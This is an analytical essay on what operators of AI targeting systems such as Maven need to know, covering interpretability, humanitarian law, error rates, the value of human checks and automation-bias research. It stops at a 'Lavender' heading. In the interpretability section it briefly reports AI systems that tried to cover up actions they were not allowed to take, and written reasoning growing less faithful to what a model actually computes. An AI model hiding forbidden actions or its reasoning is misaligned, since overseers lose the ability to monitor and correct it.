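Armed forces have reasons not to tell every operator how the software works. The most obvious is that an enemy who knows which patterns an image-recognition model responds to can paint vehicles to defeat it, and soldiers sometimes lose equipment or are captured. That is a good reason to guard the weights, the training pictures and the exact thresholds, but a weaker reason to hide from operators the conditions in which the system fails. An enemy who watches enough strikes may work out those conditions anyway, leaving only the operators unaware of them. Secrecy within a crew can also be dangerous, as when the flight engineer of the Hiroshima bomber nearly removed the containers that Parsons needed to arm the bomb.

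Trade secrecy can also make it harder for a military to understand the software it buys. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reports that in 2023 the Pentagon justified buying Palantir's proprietary Maven software without competition by naming the company as the only suitable supplier. The Pentagon has kept paying for licences, and *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) mentions a 2025 contract change worth up to $795 million for licences and support. But testers can measure how often a system errs without reading its code, and the Pentagon tested Claude without Anthropic's supervision. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle when testers have to find the cause of a fault, or when a contract stops the buyer from sharing results with its own units. A government can negotiate both points before it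 signs.

CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. One extra day of training for each of them would take about 360 person-years, at 220 working days a year. But most of them presumably never approve a strike, and those who do could take a longer course. A working model can be quick to teach, since the knowledge missing on Guam would have fitted into two sentences. Behavioural knowledge takes more training, because each new AI model puts some of it out of date.

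Requiring operators to understand more could also overload them. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an article for the US National Defense University, describes an effort to streamline routine tasks so that operators can focus on what matters most. A screen full of error rates would distract them during an attack, but they can learn most of what they need beforehand, as pilots learn stall speeds. The objection that this knowledge would not help at high speed is harder to answer. An article in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, predicts that people in fast AI-supported systems will approve decisions in bundles and defer too much to the AI's recommendations. If so, teaching them more will not restore control unless they also get fewer decisions or more time for each.

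### Why training a network does not explain it

Specialists can share only what they understand themselves. They know how they trained the network. Training usually starts from random weights. A computer runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights a little. After many repetitions the errors are small, but nobody has decided which features of a picture the network should respond to.

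A toy network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can illustrate the consequence. It gives each picture a score:

score = *a* × barrel + *b* × mud

"Barrel" is 1 if the vehicle has a gun barrel and 0 if not. "Mud" is 1 if the vehicle stands in mud and 0 if not. In the training pictures, every tank has a barrel and stands in mud, and should score 1. The lorries have no barrels and stand on dry roads, and should score 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give every picture the right score.

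Suppose *a* starts at −0.2 and *b* at 0.6. Barrel and mud always appear together in the training pictures, so each adjustment raises both weights by the same amount. The errors on those pictures reach zero when *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, but the network would then give a tank on a dry road a score of 0.1 and a tractor in a muddy field a score of 0.9.

In this example, a developer can spot the problem by reading the weights because each one belongs to a named feature. A real image network takes in pixels and may have millions of weights, and large language models have billions. None of these weights has a label such as "mud", and if the network responds to mud, it does so through many weights acting together. The developer can look up every weight and repeat every multiplication and still be unable to say what the network is responding to, so the system is opaque to its makers as well as to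 the soldier.

### What researchers can see inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's interpretability website, the company's researchers write of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years the researchers' main aim was to explain a network fully, by taking it apart into components that people can understand and describing how these combine to produce its behaviour.

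Their priorities have since changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

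Other researchers are more hopeful about understanding a network's parts. Many researchers had thought neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, were too tangled to study one by one. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire found that people can concisely describe what a neuron does and predict when it will respond. This is real progress, but it is still some way from knowing how neurons will act together on an unfamiliar picture, just as no one could have predicted from a complete parts list for the B-2 how three damp sensors would affect its take-off.

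Researchers also have tools for examining a single case. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a technique that reads out the concepts a language model represents partway through its calculation. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. In principle, an investigator could use such a technique to learn that the concept "ambulance" was active when the model recommended striking a vehicle, which would be part of a case explanation. But the investigator would have to run the tool on the same model with the same input. Anthropic's researchers, who build such tools, could not see the Pentagon's prompts or reach its copy of Claude, so the Pentagon would need its own people to do this.

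Lindsey warns that the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer is becoming a less dependable guide to how it reached that answer, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A written justification for a target can therefore sound sensible but leave out what led the model to recommend it.

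### Whether overseers can know what the machine is aiming at

In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of an essay for MIT Technology Review, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) concludes from this ignorance that it is an illusion to think humans can intervene in a war based on AI. He regards the debate about keeping humans in the loop as a comforting distraction from an "intention gap", by which he means that overseers can see what a system recommends but cannot know what it intends.

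Suppose two systems both recommend destroying a bridge. The developers of one trained it to cut off enemy supplies. The developers of the other assumed that all the traffic in the training data was military, so they rewarded it for any drop in traffic. An officer who sees the same bridge and the same sensible reasons will approve both recommendations. The difference may become apparent only later, when the second system recommends attacking a road full of refugees. This can happen even if machines don't have intentions as people do, because two systems can agree on every case so far and differ on the next, as two toy networks with different weights for barrel and mud would.

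A reply on the web forum LessWrong, titled *measure what the machine does not what it means*, gives the opposite advice. This is good advice for image recognition, since testers can collect thousands of pictures of the relevant vehicles and count the mistakes. It is harder to follow with a language model that suggests whole plans, because each plan is partly new and testers may have few similar ones to count mistakes in. Behaviour can also mislead, and Lindsey mentions AI systems that tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Maoz's argument is therefore stronger against the parts of Maven that suggest courses of action than against the yellow boxes.

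### What a few people can monopolise

A small group can already monopolise knowledge of how a weapon behaves. If only the testers know that an image-recognition model does badly in towns, they or their superiors decide which units hear about it, which gives them some power over those units. An armed force can end this monopoly by sharing the test results or letting others run tests. With Maven, this knowledge seems to have been divided among three organisations. Anthropic had its own tests of Claude, Palantir knew how Maven used Claude, and the Pentagon had its trial results and could observe the system in real operations.

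Nobody has a full causal understanding of a large network, but specialists do have better working models of it than soldiers. They would suspect sooner that a network was responding to mud instead of tanks, and would know to test it on pictures of tanks on dry roads. They can pass on a suspicion like that in a sentence or two. But a commander who defers to specialists because they supposedly know why the network identifies one vehicle as a tank and another as a lorry is relying on knowledge that nobody has. It is more useful to ask them which pictures they tested the network on, and how many came from places like the one where the commander plans to use it.

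## Deciding whether to use the weapon in a given place

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target, an area and a length of time, rather than a specific building to strike. The weapon picks out the individual objects later, possibly when nobody can call it back. So somebody has to foresee, before the launch, what the weapon will strike in that place during that time.

### What the law requires before an attack

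The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A military objective is, roughly, something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The same people must also refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage they hope to gain.

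The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies these rules to autonomous weapons. When users activate a weapon, they must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. On this view, if they don't know whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, activating it is an indiscriminate attack and therefore unlawful, even if it hits only tanks.

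In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law, disagrees about the timing of verification. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, working out an object's legal status, and identifying the actual object that the weapon will attack. Nobody can complete the last part before the weapon has found something, so Sari concludes that users cannot fully meet the verification duty at launch.

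This dispute matters more to lawyers than to someone judging an operator's knowledge, because on either view the operator needs to know how well the weapon tells lawful targets from other things in the place where it will be active. The operator must foresee how the weapon will sort the objects it meets if the ICRC is right, and needs grounds for relying on the weapon to do part of the verifying if Sari is right.

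### What someone has to find out

For a weapon that attacks without further approval, the user or somebody advising the user has to know:

- the target profile, meaning the sensor readings that trigger an attack, and what else in the area could produce the same readings
- the area, and which military and civilian objects are in it
- the duration, and what could arrive or change during that time
- the conditions, such as light, weather, the state of the ground and anything the enemy does to deceive the sensors
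- the error rates in those conditions, meaning how many real targets the weapon misses and how many other objects it attacks

Specialists can supply the target profile and the error rates, but only people with current intelligence on the area know what is there and what may drive into it.

Duration matters most for objects whose legal status changes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that the enemy is using to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is used that way. An attack an hour after the soldiers got out would be unlawful even if the weapon recognised the vehicle perfectly, so knowing the weapon better would not help the operator. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

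Users must know some facts about how the weapon works and why it might fail, and these can be short enough to state in a sentence. The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with guided bombs. A soldier who uses a guided bomb has to know whether a laser or satellite signals guide it, because smoke can block a laser and false signals can mislead a satellite receiver. An article in Just Security notes that the feed from an infrared satellite contains no information about colour. Someone who knows this can tell, without running a test, that the feed can't be used to distinguish a civilian vehicle from a military one if they differ only in colour.

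### One detector in two places

Error rates seem simpler to use, but an operator can know them exactly and still badly misjudge an attack. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. An armed force uses it in two districts, each with 1,000 vehicles. In the first, 100 of the vehicles are military. In the second, only 10 are. On average the results would be:

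| | 100 military vehicles | 10 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 18 | 19.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both districts. But the second has so many civilian vehicles and so few military ones that the detector flags more civilian vehicles than military ones, even though it flags only a small percentage of the civilian vehicles and nearly all of the military ones. If the weapon attacked everything it flagged, about two thirds of its attacks there would hit civilians. For 84 per cent of its flags there to be correct, it would have to flag only about 0.18 per cent of civilian vehicles by mistake, one eleventh as many as it does.

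A single accuracy figure would not show this. The detector correctly classifies 97.7 per cent of all vehicles, flagged or not, in the first district and 98 per cent in the second, even though most of its flags in the second are wrong.

To be warned, the commander needs to know how the detector behaves, specifically its two separate error rates, and to have an estimate of how many military vehicles are present. Understanding the detector's inner workings would not have provided that warning. The estimate has to come from a source other than the detector, because a commander who counted its flags in the second district would believe there were about 29 military vehicles, nearly three times the true number.

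The commander can also use the same knowledge to raise the share of flags that are right. Suppose intelligence indicates that 8 of the 10 military vehicles are on one stretch of road, along with 40 civilian ones. If the commander confines the weapon to that road, it will on average flag 7.6 military vehicles and 0.8 civilian ones, so about 90 per cent of its flags will be right. This requires no change to the detector, but the commander gives up the chance to hit the other two military vehicles.

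### Wood's case for prediction without explanation

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that users of a weapon mainly need to be able to predict what it will do. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, including some missiles that home in on enemy radar signals and the guns that defend ships against missiles, which go mostly by an object's speed and heading. A soldier needs to know when such a weapon will work properly and when it won't. Wood accepts that knowing why may help the soldier learn this faster, but a soldier can learn it without being able to design or repair the weapon.

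Wood argues that opaque AI is not unique in being able to surprise its users. One example, from Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who has written on military AI for UNIDIR, is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its users cannot know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is down there. Wood replies that this is also true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even of a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input. In Wood's view, users need to be able to predict what the system will do given a certain input. If the drone always turns back at water, they can rely on that without knowing whether there is any water in the tunnels.

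Wood argues that an explanation cannot help during an attack by a weapon that is off the loop, because nobody is there to read it. An explanation given in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter an object, so it would either be too long to use or leave out cases that matter. Explanations do help designers find out why a system made a mistake and correct it. Wood doubts that they help a soldier supervising a system under time pressure as much, but experiments can test this.

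Wood also thinks explanations could make deployment less careful. An armed force might check only that a system counts as "explainable", then assume that anyone with general training can operate it. It might then cut operators' long practice with that particular system, which Wood thinks is what makes their predictions reliable.

### What a dog handler knows

Wood wants armed forces to think of the soldier as being like the handler of a combat assault dog. The handler can't know exactly what the dog is thinking, and it sometimes does something unexpected. But after long training together, the handler can usually predict what it will do and in which situations it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know far more about why dogs act as they do, but would probably predict this dog's behavior less well.

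Wood gives the example of a pet dog, Buddy. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing, including when Buddy thinks there might be food about and when Buddy knows there is food and wants to reach it before Wood does. The second of these means Buddy needs a leash at once. Wood could describe it to a stranger as faster and more frantic, but that wouldn't help much if the stranger didn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

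The example shows that familiarity can be more useful than an explanation. It is weaker evidence that a handler can do without understanding causes, because Wood classifies Buddy's sniffing by what Buddy is after. "He has smelled food" is a rough causal explanation, and it lets Wood predict what Buddy will do on a street that is new to them. People easily form such explanations of dogs' behavior because dogs want food and company much as people do. Nobody has a comparable intuition about a network that may be responding to mud.

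A dog handler works with one dog for years and sees what happens each time, while a weapon's crew may get no such feedback and may have to relearn how the weapon behaves after a software update. Every weapon running the same network will also tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one dog's misbehavior doesn't affect other dogs.

### Limits that the user sets before the launch

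In the 2026 article, Wood argues that a person can control a weapon off the loop by narrowing what it can do. The equipment sets some limits, since a weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. The user sets others by choosing where and when to use the weapon and what its sensors must detect before it attacks.

Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. The user can keep it away from building sites, or release it over farmland at night, when farmers have gone home and enemy tanks are still in the fields. If the weapon then destroys tanks, it does so because the user wanted tanks destroyed there. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".

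The argument allows for weapons that make mistakes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing may kill a civilian inside, yet still controls the grenade. But Wood does require users to be competent, so they must know enough about the weapon to foresee reasonably well what it will do and to choose limits that make a difference. Wood also assumes that the weapon doesn't keep learning after launch, because a weapon that did might stop behaving as it had when the user set the limits.

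Like the sniffing example, the anti-tank example contains more causal knowledge than Wood's general claim suggests. A user who knows that the weapon identifies tanks by weight, noise and shape can work out that it might attack a bulldozer. Wood even suggests switching off the vibration sensor where the ground is soft, because tanks barely shake soft ground. Someone with only a list of past results could not have thought of that unless the list included results on soft ground. Wood makes a good case that operators can do without engineering knowledge and explanations of individual cases, but in all the examples of good use, the user has a working model of the system.

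Wood contrasts these weapons with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over their judgement, and regards decision-support software as the typical case. The user of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas an analyst whose software proposes a target first may simply accept it. On this account, people can have firmer control over a weapon that fires by itself than over software that only gives advice.

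The 2024 article also assumed that most autonomous weapons in use were simple and that most AI in military systems was simple enough to be transparent. This assumption still fits much of the current use of weapons that fire by themselves. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. Sari gives a similar account. But both also report that machine learning is making it possible to attack more kinds of targets in more kinds of places. The assumption no longer fits targeting software such as Maven, whose networks are opaque even to their makers.

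### Weapons that their operators cannot understand

The arms-policy organisation Article 36 would prohibit some of the weapons that Wood would allow. Its *Target profiles* (2020) proposed banning systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force, that apply force under conditions that people cannot effectively understand, or that target people. Article 36 (2024) again called for a rule requiring users to sufficiently understand a weapon, including what would trigger it, and for a ban on weapons that make this impossible.

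Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the organisation, set out the reasoning:

1. Users are responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful.
2. To judge this, they have to predict what the weapon will do in that place.
3. To predict it, they have to understand how the weapon functions.
4. If a weapon does not allow such understanding, users cannot make sound judgements about it or meaningfully control it, so states should prohibit it.

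Moyes thinks a user should be able to give "a sufficient working account" of the weapon, and above all of the outside circumstances that will make it apply force. He does not expect users to read computer code, just as the three speakers could talk over an online platform whose inner workings none of them fully understood. Anyone who knows that the sensor-fused shell targets warm engines can meet this fairly modest requirement.

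This requirement is much harder to meet when the weapon uses a trained network. Suppose developers have trained a weapon on pictures of tanks and do not know which features it responds to. Moyes points out that the user could describe the trigger only as some resemblance to a tank, one that is "totally abstract and unexplainable". That description restates what the user wants the weapon to do, but the user cannot tell from it what else might trigger the weapon.

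The ICRC similarly holds that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. In August, the ICRC (2026) again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. But lawyers have not settled the matter. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy, begins its list of questions with whether an AI process with an unexplainable outcome can count as discriminating.

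The third step in Article 36's argument is the weakest, because people often predict things reliably without understanding them, as a handler does with a dog. If testers have shown a detector 10,000 vehicles in open desert and it has flagged 2 per cent of the civilian ones as targets, a commander can expect about the same error rate in the same desert tomorrow. Applied strictly, the proposal would also rule out almost any weapon that recognises targets with a trained network, however well it did in tests. Some of the ban's supporters may want that, but they would then have to justify it in cases where a commander's only alternative is a simpler weapon that hits more civilians.

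### Predictable, understandable, or both

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) separates two demands that often appear together. AI should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for intelligible reasons.

A weapon can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. The detector is predictable in the desert, though nobody understands it. The sensor-fused shell is easy to understand, but over farmland nobody can predict whether it will hit a tank or a tractor, since that depends on which vehicle's engine is warm when it arrives. Behavioural knowledge concerns predictability, while a working model and case explanations concern understandability.

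The distinction matters for the wording of a ban. The summary of the ICRC's paper proposes prohibiting weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, but the paper's detailed recommendations use "and" instead. Read literally, the "or" version bans a weapon only if it fails all three tests, so a predictable weapon that nobody can explain would remain legal. The "and" version would ban that weapon, because failing any one test is enough. Wood could accept the "or" version but not the "and" version.

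Neither predictability nor understandability is easy to certify. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, found that both depend partly on the user and partly on the surroundings, and that there is no universal way to measure them. A weapon may be predictable over open sea but unpredictable in a harbour, so a ban on "unpredictable weapons" would have to specify where and to whom they are unpredictable.

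Experts disagree about such a ban, perhaps partly because both qualities are hard to certify. According to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, they commonly agree that unpredictable weapons make it harder to obey the law, but dispute whether unpredictability can be a criterion for banning a weapon.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

The two positions differ most in practice when a weapon is used somewhere new. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a US Air Force algorithm that turned out to be right only about 25 per cent of the time. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited in the article, calls such systems brittle. They can fail when they have to work from a different viewpoint than the one in most of their training pictures. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures, but armed forces may have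 many overhead images and very few of any other kind.

A track record offers no guidance here, because it covers only the conditions in which it was recorded. Wood would recommend limits that keep the weapon within the conditions it has been tested in. That is sound advice, but no village is exactly like the test range. The soil may be redder, the lorries older and the sun lower. To decide which of these differences matter, a commander needs some causal knowledge, at least a rough idea of what the weapon responds to.

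The district with 10 military vehicles among 1,000 shows the uses and limits of such an idea. Suppose the testers measured the 2 per cent error rate on cars and vans, but at harvest time 100 of the 990 civilian vehicles are combine harvesters and large tractors, and the detector flags 40 per cent of these machines. It will wrongly flag about 40 farm machines and 18 other civilian vehicles, and correctly flag about 9.5 military ones. Only 14 per cent of its flags will be right, whereas the commander, who did the earlier sum correctly, expects 32 per cent.

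An operator who knows only the error rates has no reason to think about the harvest. Operators have good reason to worry if they also know that the detector responds to patterns learned from pictures of military vehicles, and that its training included few farm machines. They still can't work out the 40 per cent figure from this knowledge, because that requires showing the detector pictures of harvesters and counting its errors.

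An operator's understanding of what a weapon responds to can also be wrong. An operator might believe that a detector recognises tanks by their gun barrels, and so feel safe releasing it near tractors, when it has learned to respond to mud. The manufacturer of a simple sensor can state what triggers it, and a test can confirm this, but an operator mostly has only suspicions about what triggers a trained network. Those suspicions are a good reason to hold the weapon back or ask for another test, but a poor reason to use it in conditions where nobody has tested it. The decision is harder still because an enemy who learns where a weapon works well will try to fight under other conditions.

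Testers and operators will not foresee every failure. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that problems with data will cause autonomous systems to fail in ways that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Limits on the weapon still help, because they restrict the damage even when nobody foresaw the cause. A weapon that carries one warhead and switches itself off after an hour can make only one wrong attack, whatever goes wrong. But if a commander launches a hundred of them with the same software, they may all make the same mistake.

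## Checking the machine's recommendation before a strike

With a decision-support system, a person sees each recommended target before anyone attacks it and can reject mistakes that no limit on place or time would have prevented. Palantir cites this step when it defends Maven, but witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person who also rejects good recommendations can make matters worse.

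### When a human check helps

Four numbers decide whether the check is worth having:

- *p* is the share of strike recommendations that are wrong
- *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects
- *k* is the cost of a wrong strike relative to the cost of a strike wrongly withheld

A recommendation is wrong if a commander who knew all the facts would not order the strike. Usually that is because the target is civilian, but a lawful strike may also be a mistake, for example if it turns a whole district against the force. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

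Without a check, forces carry out every recommendation, and a share *p* of the strikes are wrong. The operator's rejections prevent a share *p* × *h* of wrong strikes, each of which would have cost *k*. They also block a share (1 − *p*) × *f* of strikes that should have gone ahead. So the check helps when

*p* × *h* × *k* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 10 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an operator who rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones stops 60 of the 100 wrong strikes and blocks 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 40 wrong strikes and 45 wrongly withheld, or 85 errors, compared with 100 if the operator had approved every recommendation.

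Now suppose a better machine gets only 1 per cent wrong. The same operator stops 6 of the 10 wrong strikes but blocks 49.5 right ones on average, so the errors rise from 10 to 53.5. Counting errors equally makes the check look harmful. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a withheld one, the check is worth having again:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Relative cost of a wrong strike (*k*) | Cost without the check | Cost with the check |
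|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 53.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 89.5 |

When 1 per cent of the machine's recommendations are wrong, this operator's check is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is more than 8.25 times as bad as withholding a correct one. When 0.1 per cent are wrong, it must be more than about 83 times as bad.

No test can determine *k*, because it is a moral and military judgement that depends on the situation. A commander who decides not to bomb a warehouse can often bomb it the next day, so *k* is high. On a ship under missile attack, wrongly withholding fire may kill the crew, so *k* may be below 1. This is one reason navies let their defences fire automatically, while few people would accept automatic strikes on buildings.

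### How little anyone outside knows about the error rate

Outsiders can barely estimate *p* for the systems now in use. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for this technology and measure the accuracy of object labels rather than of recommended strikes, so *p* might be much lower or higher. A checker should still know about the drop in bad weather, so that they can look harder in those conditions.

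Field results are also inconclusive. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The rise in deaths is weak evidence that the software increased harm, because deaths can also rise when a campaign grows or commanders accept more risk to civilians. Palantir has meanwhile made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

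### What the operator's knowledge changes

An operator who knows nothing relevant can only reject recommendations at random, and so rejects the same share of wrong ones as of right ones. Then *h* equals *f*, and the condition simplifies to *p* × *k* > 1 − *p*. But whenever that holds, it would be better still to reject every recommendation and switch the software off. A check by such an operator is therefore never the best choice, however conscientious the operator is.

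Telling operators to be more suspicious does not solve this, because suspicion makes them reject more of the right recommendations as well as more of the wrong ones. With 1 per cent of recommendations wrong and *k* at 10, suppose a warning leads the operator to reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also 20 per cent of the right ones. The weighted error total rises from 89.5 to 218. If the operator rejects the same 80 per cent of wrong ones but still only 5 per cent of the right ones, the total falls to 69.5. Useful knowledge has this second effect because it helps the operator tell bad recommendations from good ones.

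In the district at harvest time, the detector correctly flags about 9.5 military vehicles and wrongly flags about 40 farm machines and 18 other civilian vehicles. Suppose an operator is told in one sentence that the training pictures included few farm machines, and so looks again at every flag in a field. The operator rejects 36 of the 40 farm machines and, on average, half a military vehicle. That is about 62 per cent of the wrong flags (*h*) and about 5 per cent of the correct ones (*f*). The share of flags that are correct rises from 14 to 29 per cent.

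That is a real improvement, but about seven in ten of the remaining strikes would still hit civilian vehicles. The formula only compares checking with not checking, so a commander cannot use it to establish that the remaining strikes are lawful.

### Why checks get worse as machines improve

The formula treats *h* as fixed, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

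Something similar may happen to an operator whose software is nearly always right. If the operator's *h* falls from 60 to 45 per cent, checking a machine with a 1 per cent error rate does more good than harm only when *k* is above 11. In the example where *k* was 10, the check would now do slightly more harm than good, even though neither the procedure nor the operator's knowledge has changed.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone beat the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI alone was better. Few of these experiments resemble a strike, but the pattern makes sense because a person improves on a good machine mainly by having information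 that the machine lacks, such as that a school has moved into the building.

### What people do with unreliable advice

Operators also have to use what they know when the machine disagrees with them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or civilian target. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had been and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the decision.

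When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers most of the time. About 70 per cent of their first answers were right, but only about 50 per cent of their final ones. Because the robot's advice was random, half of it was wrong, and a final accuracy of 50 per cent means that participants rejected right and wrong advice equally often, so their checking was no better than chance.

Overtrust was more likely in this experiment than it would be in a well-run headquarters. Participants saw each picture for less than a second, which gave them good reason to doubt their memory, and nobody showed them how often the robot was wrong. An officer with a live video feed and a table of error rates is better placed to check a recommendation, but one with a few seconds per target and no error rates is in much the same position as the volunteers.

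Operators may need more education about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined this question with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI. The experimenters varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

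People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short general course on AI could move a wary recruit into the most credulous group. But the study doesn't show what a course would do, because the experimenters taught no one, and people who already knew a lot about AI probably differed from the others in many ways. It also measured general knowledge of AI. An operator who has learned that one particular detector confuses harvesters with tanks has a reason to reject particular flags, which a lecture on neural networks does not provide.

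### Whether an explanation of each recommendation helps

Designers often propose giving the checker an explanation of each recommendation, such as a highlighted patch of the picture or a paragraph of reasons. Experiments from 2025 give mixed support for this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

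*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports the related result that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Accepting more recommendations, whether right or wrong, lowers *f*, which is welcome, but it also lowers *h*. If wrong strikes are rare and very harmful, the drop in *h* can do more harm than the drop in *f* does good.

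*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reported similar findings earlier, using tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Teams of the two did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The participants in these studies were not experts, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a test of 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. A good model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with pictures that highlighted what the model had responded to. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding the highlighted pictures reduced that drop to 9.1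 points, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The pictures could reveal that a model was relying on irrelevant details, but the clinicians mostly did not use them to catch this.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI that sometimes pointed to the wrong exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. A line drawn through the maze does this because a person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

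A targeting system can offer something similar by linking a recommendation to the dated photograph, intercepted message or report behind it, so that the officer can open it. A sentence such as "the building's layout is consistent with a barracks" gives the officer no source to check. None of these experiments involved soldiers choosing targets, and people who do so every day might learn to read explanations better than volunteers do. Still, an armed force that bought a targeting system for its explanations would be relying on an effect that researchers have often failed to find.

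### Two kinds of ignorance

A person can check a recommendation badly because they do not know how old the data behind it is, who entered it or whether anyone has confirmed it. Or they may not know how the software turned the data into a recommendation. Dates, named sources and a fresh photograph deal with old data, which studying the algorithm cannot correct. If the software misreads good data, the checker needs test results and a working understanding of what the software responds to. Three recent cases involve both kinds of ignorance to different degrees, and important facts about each remain disputed or secret.

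### Lavender

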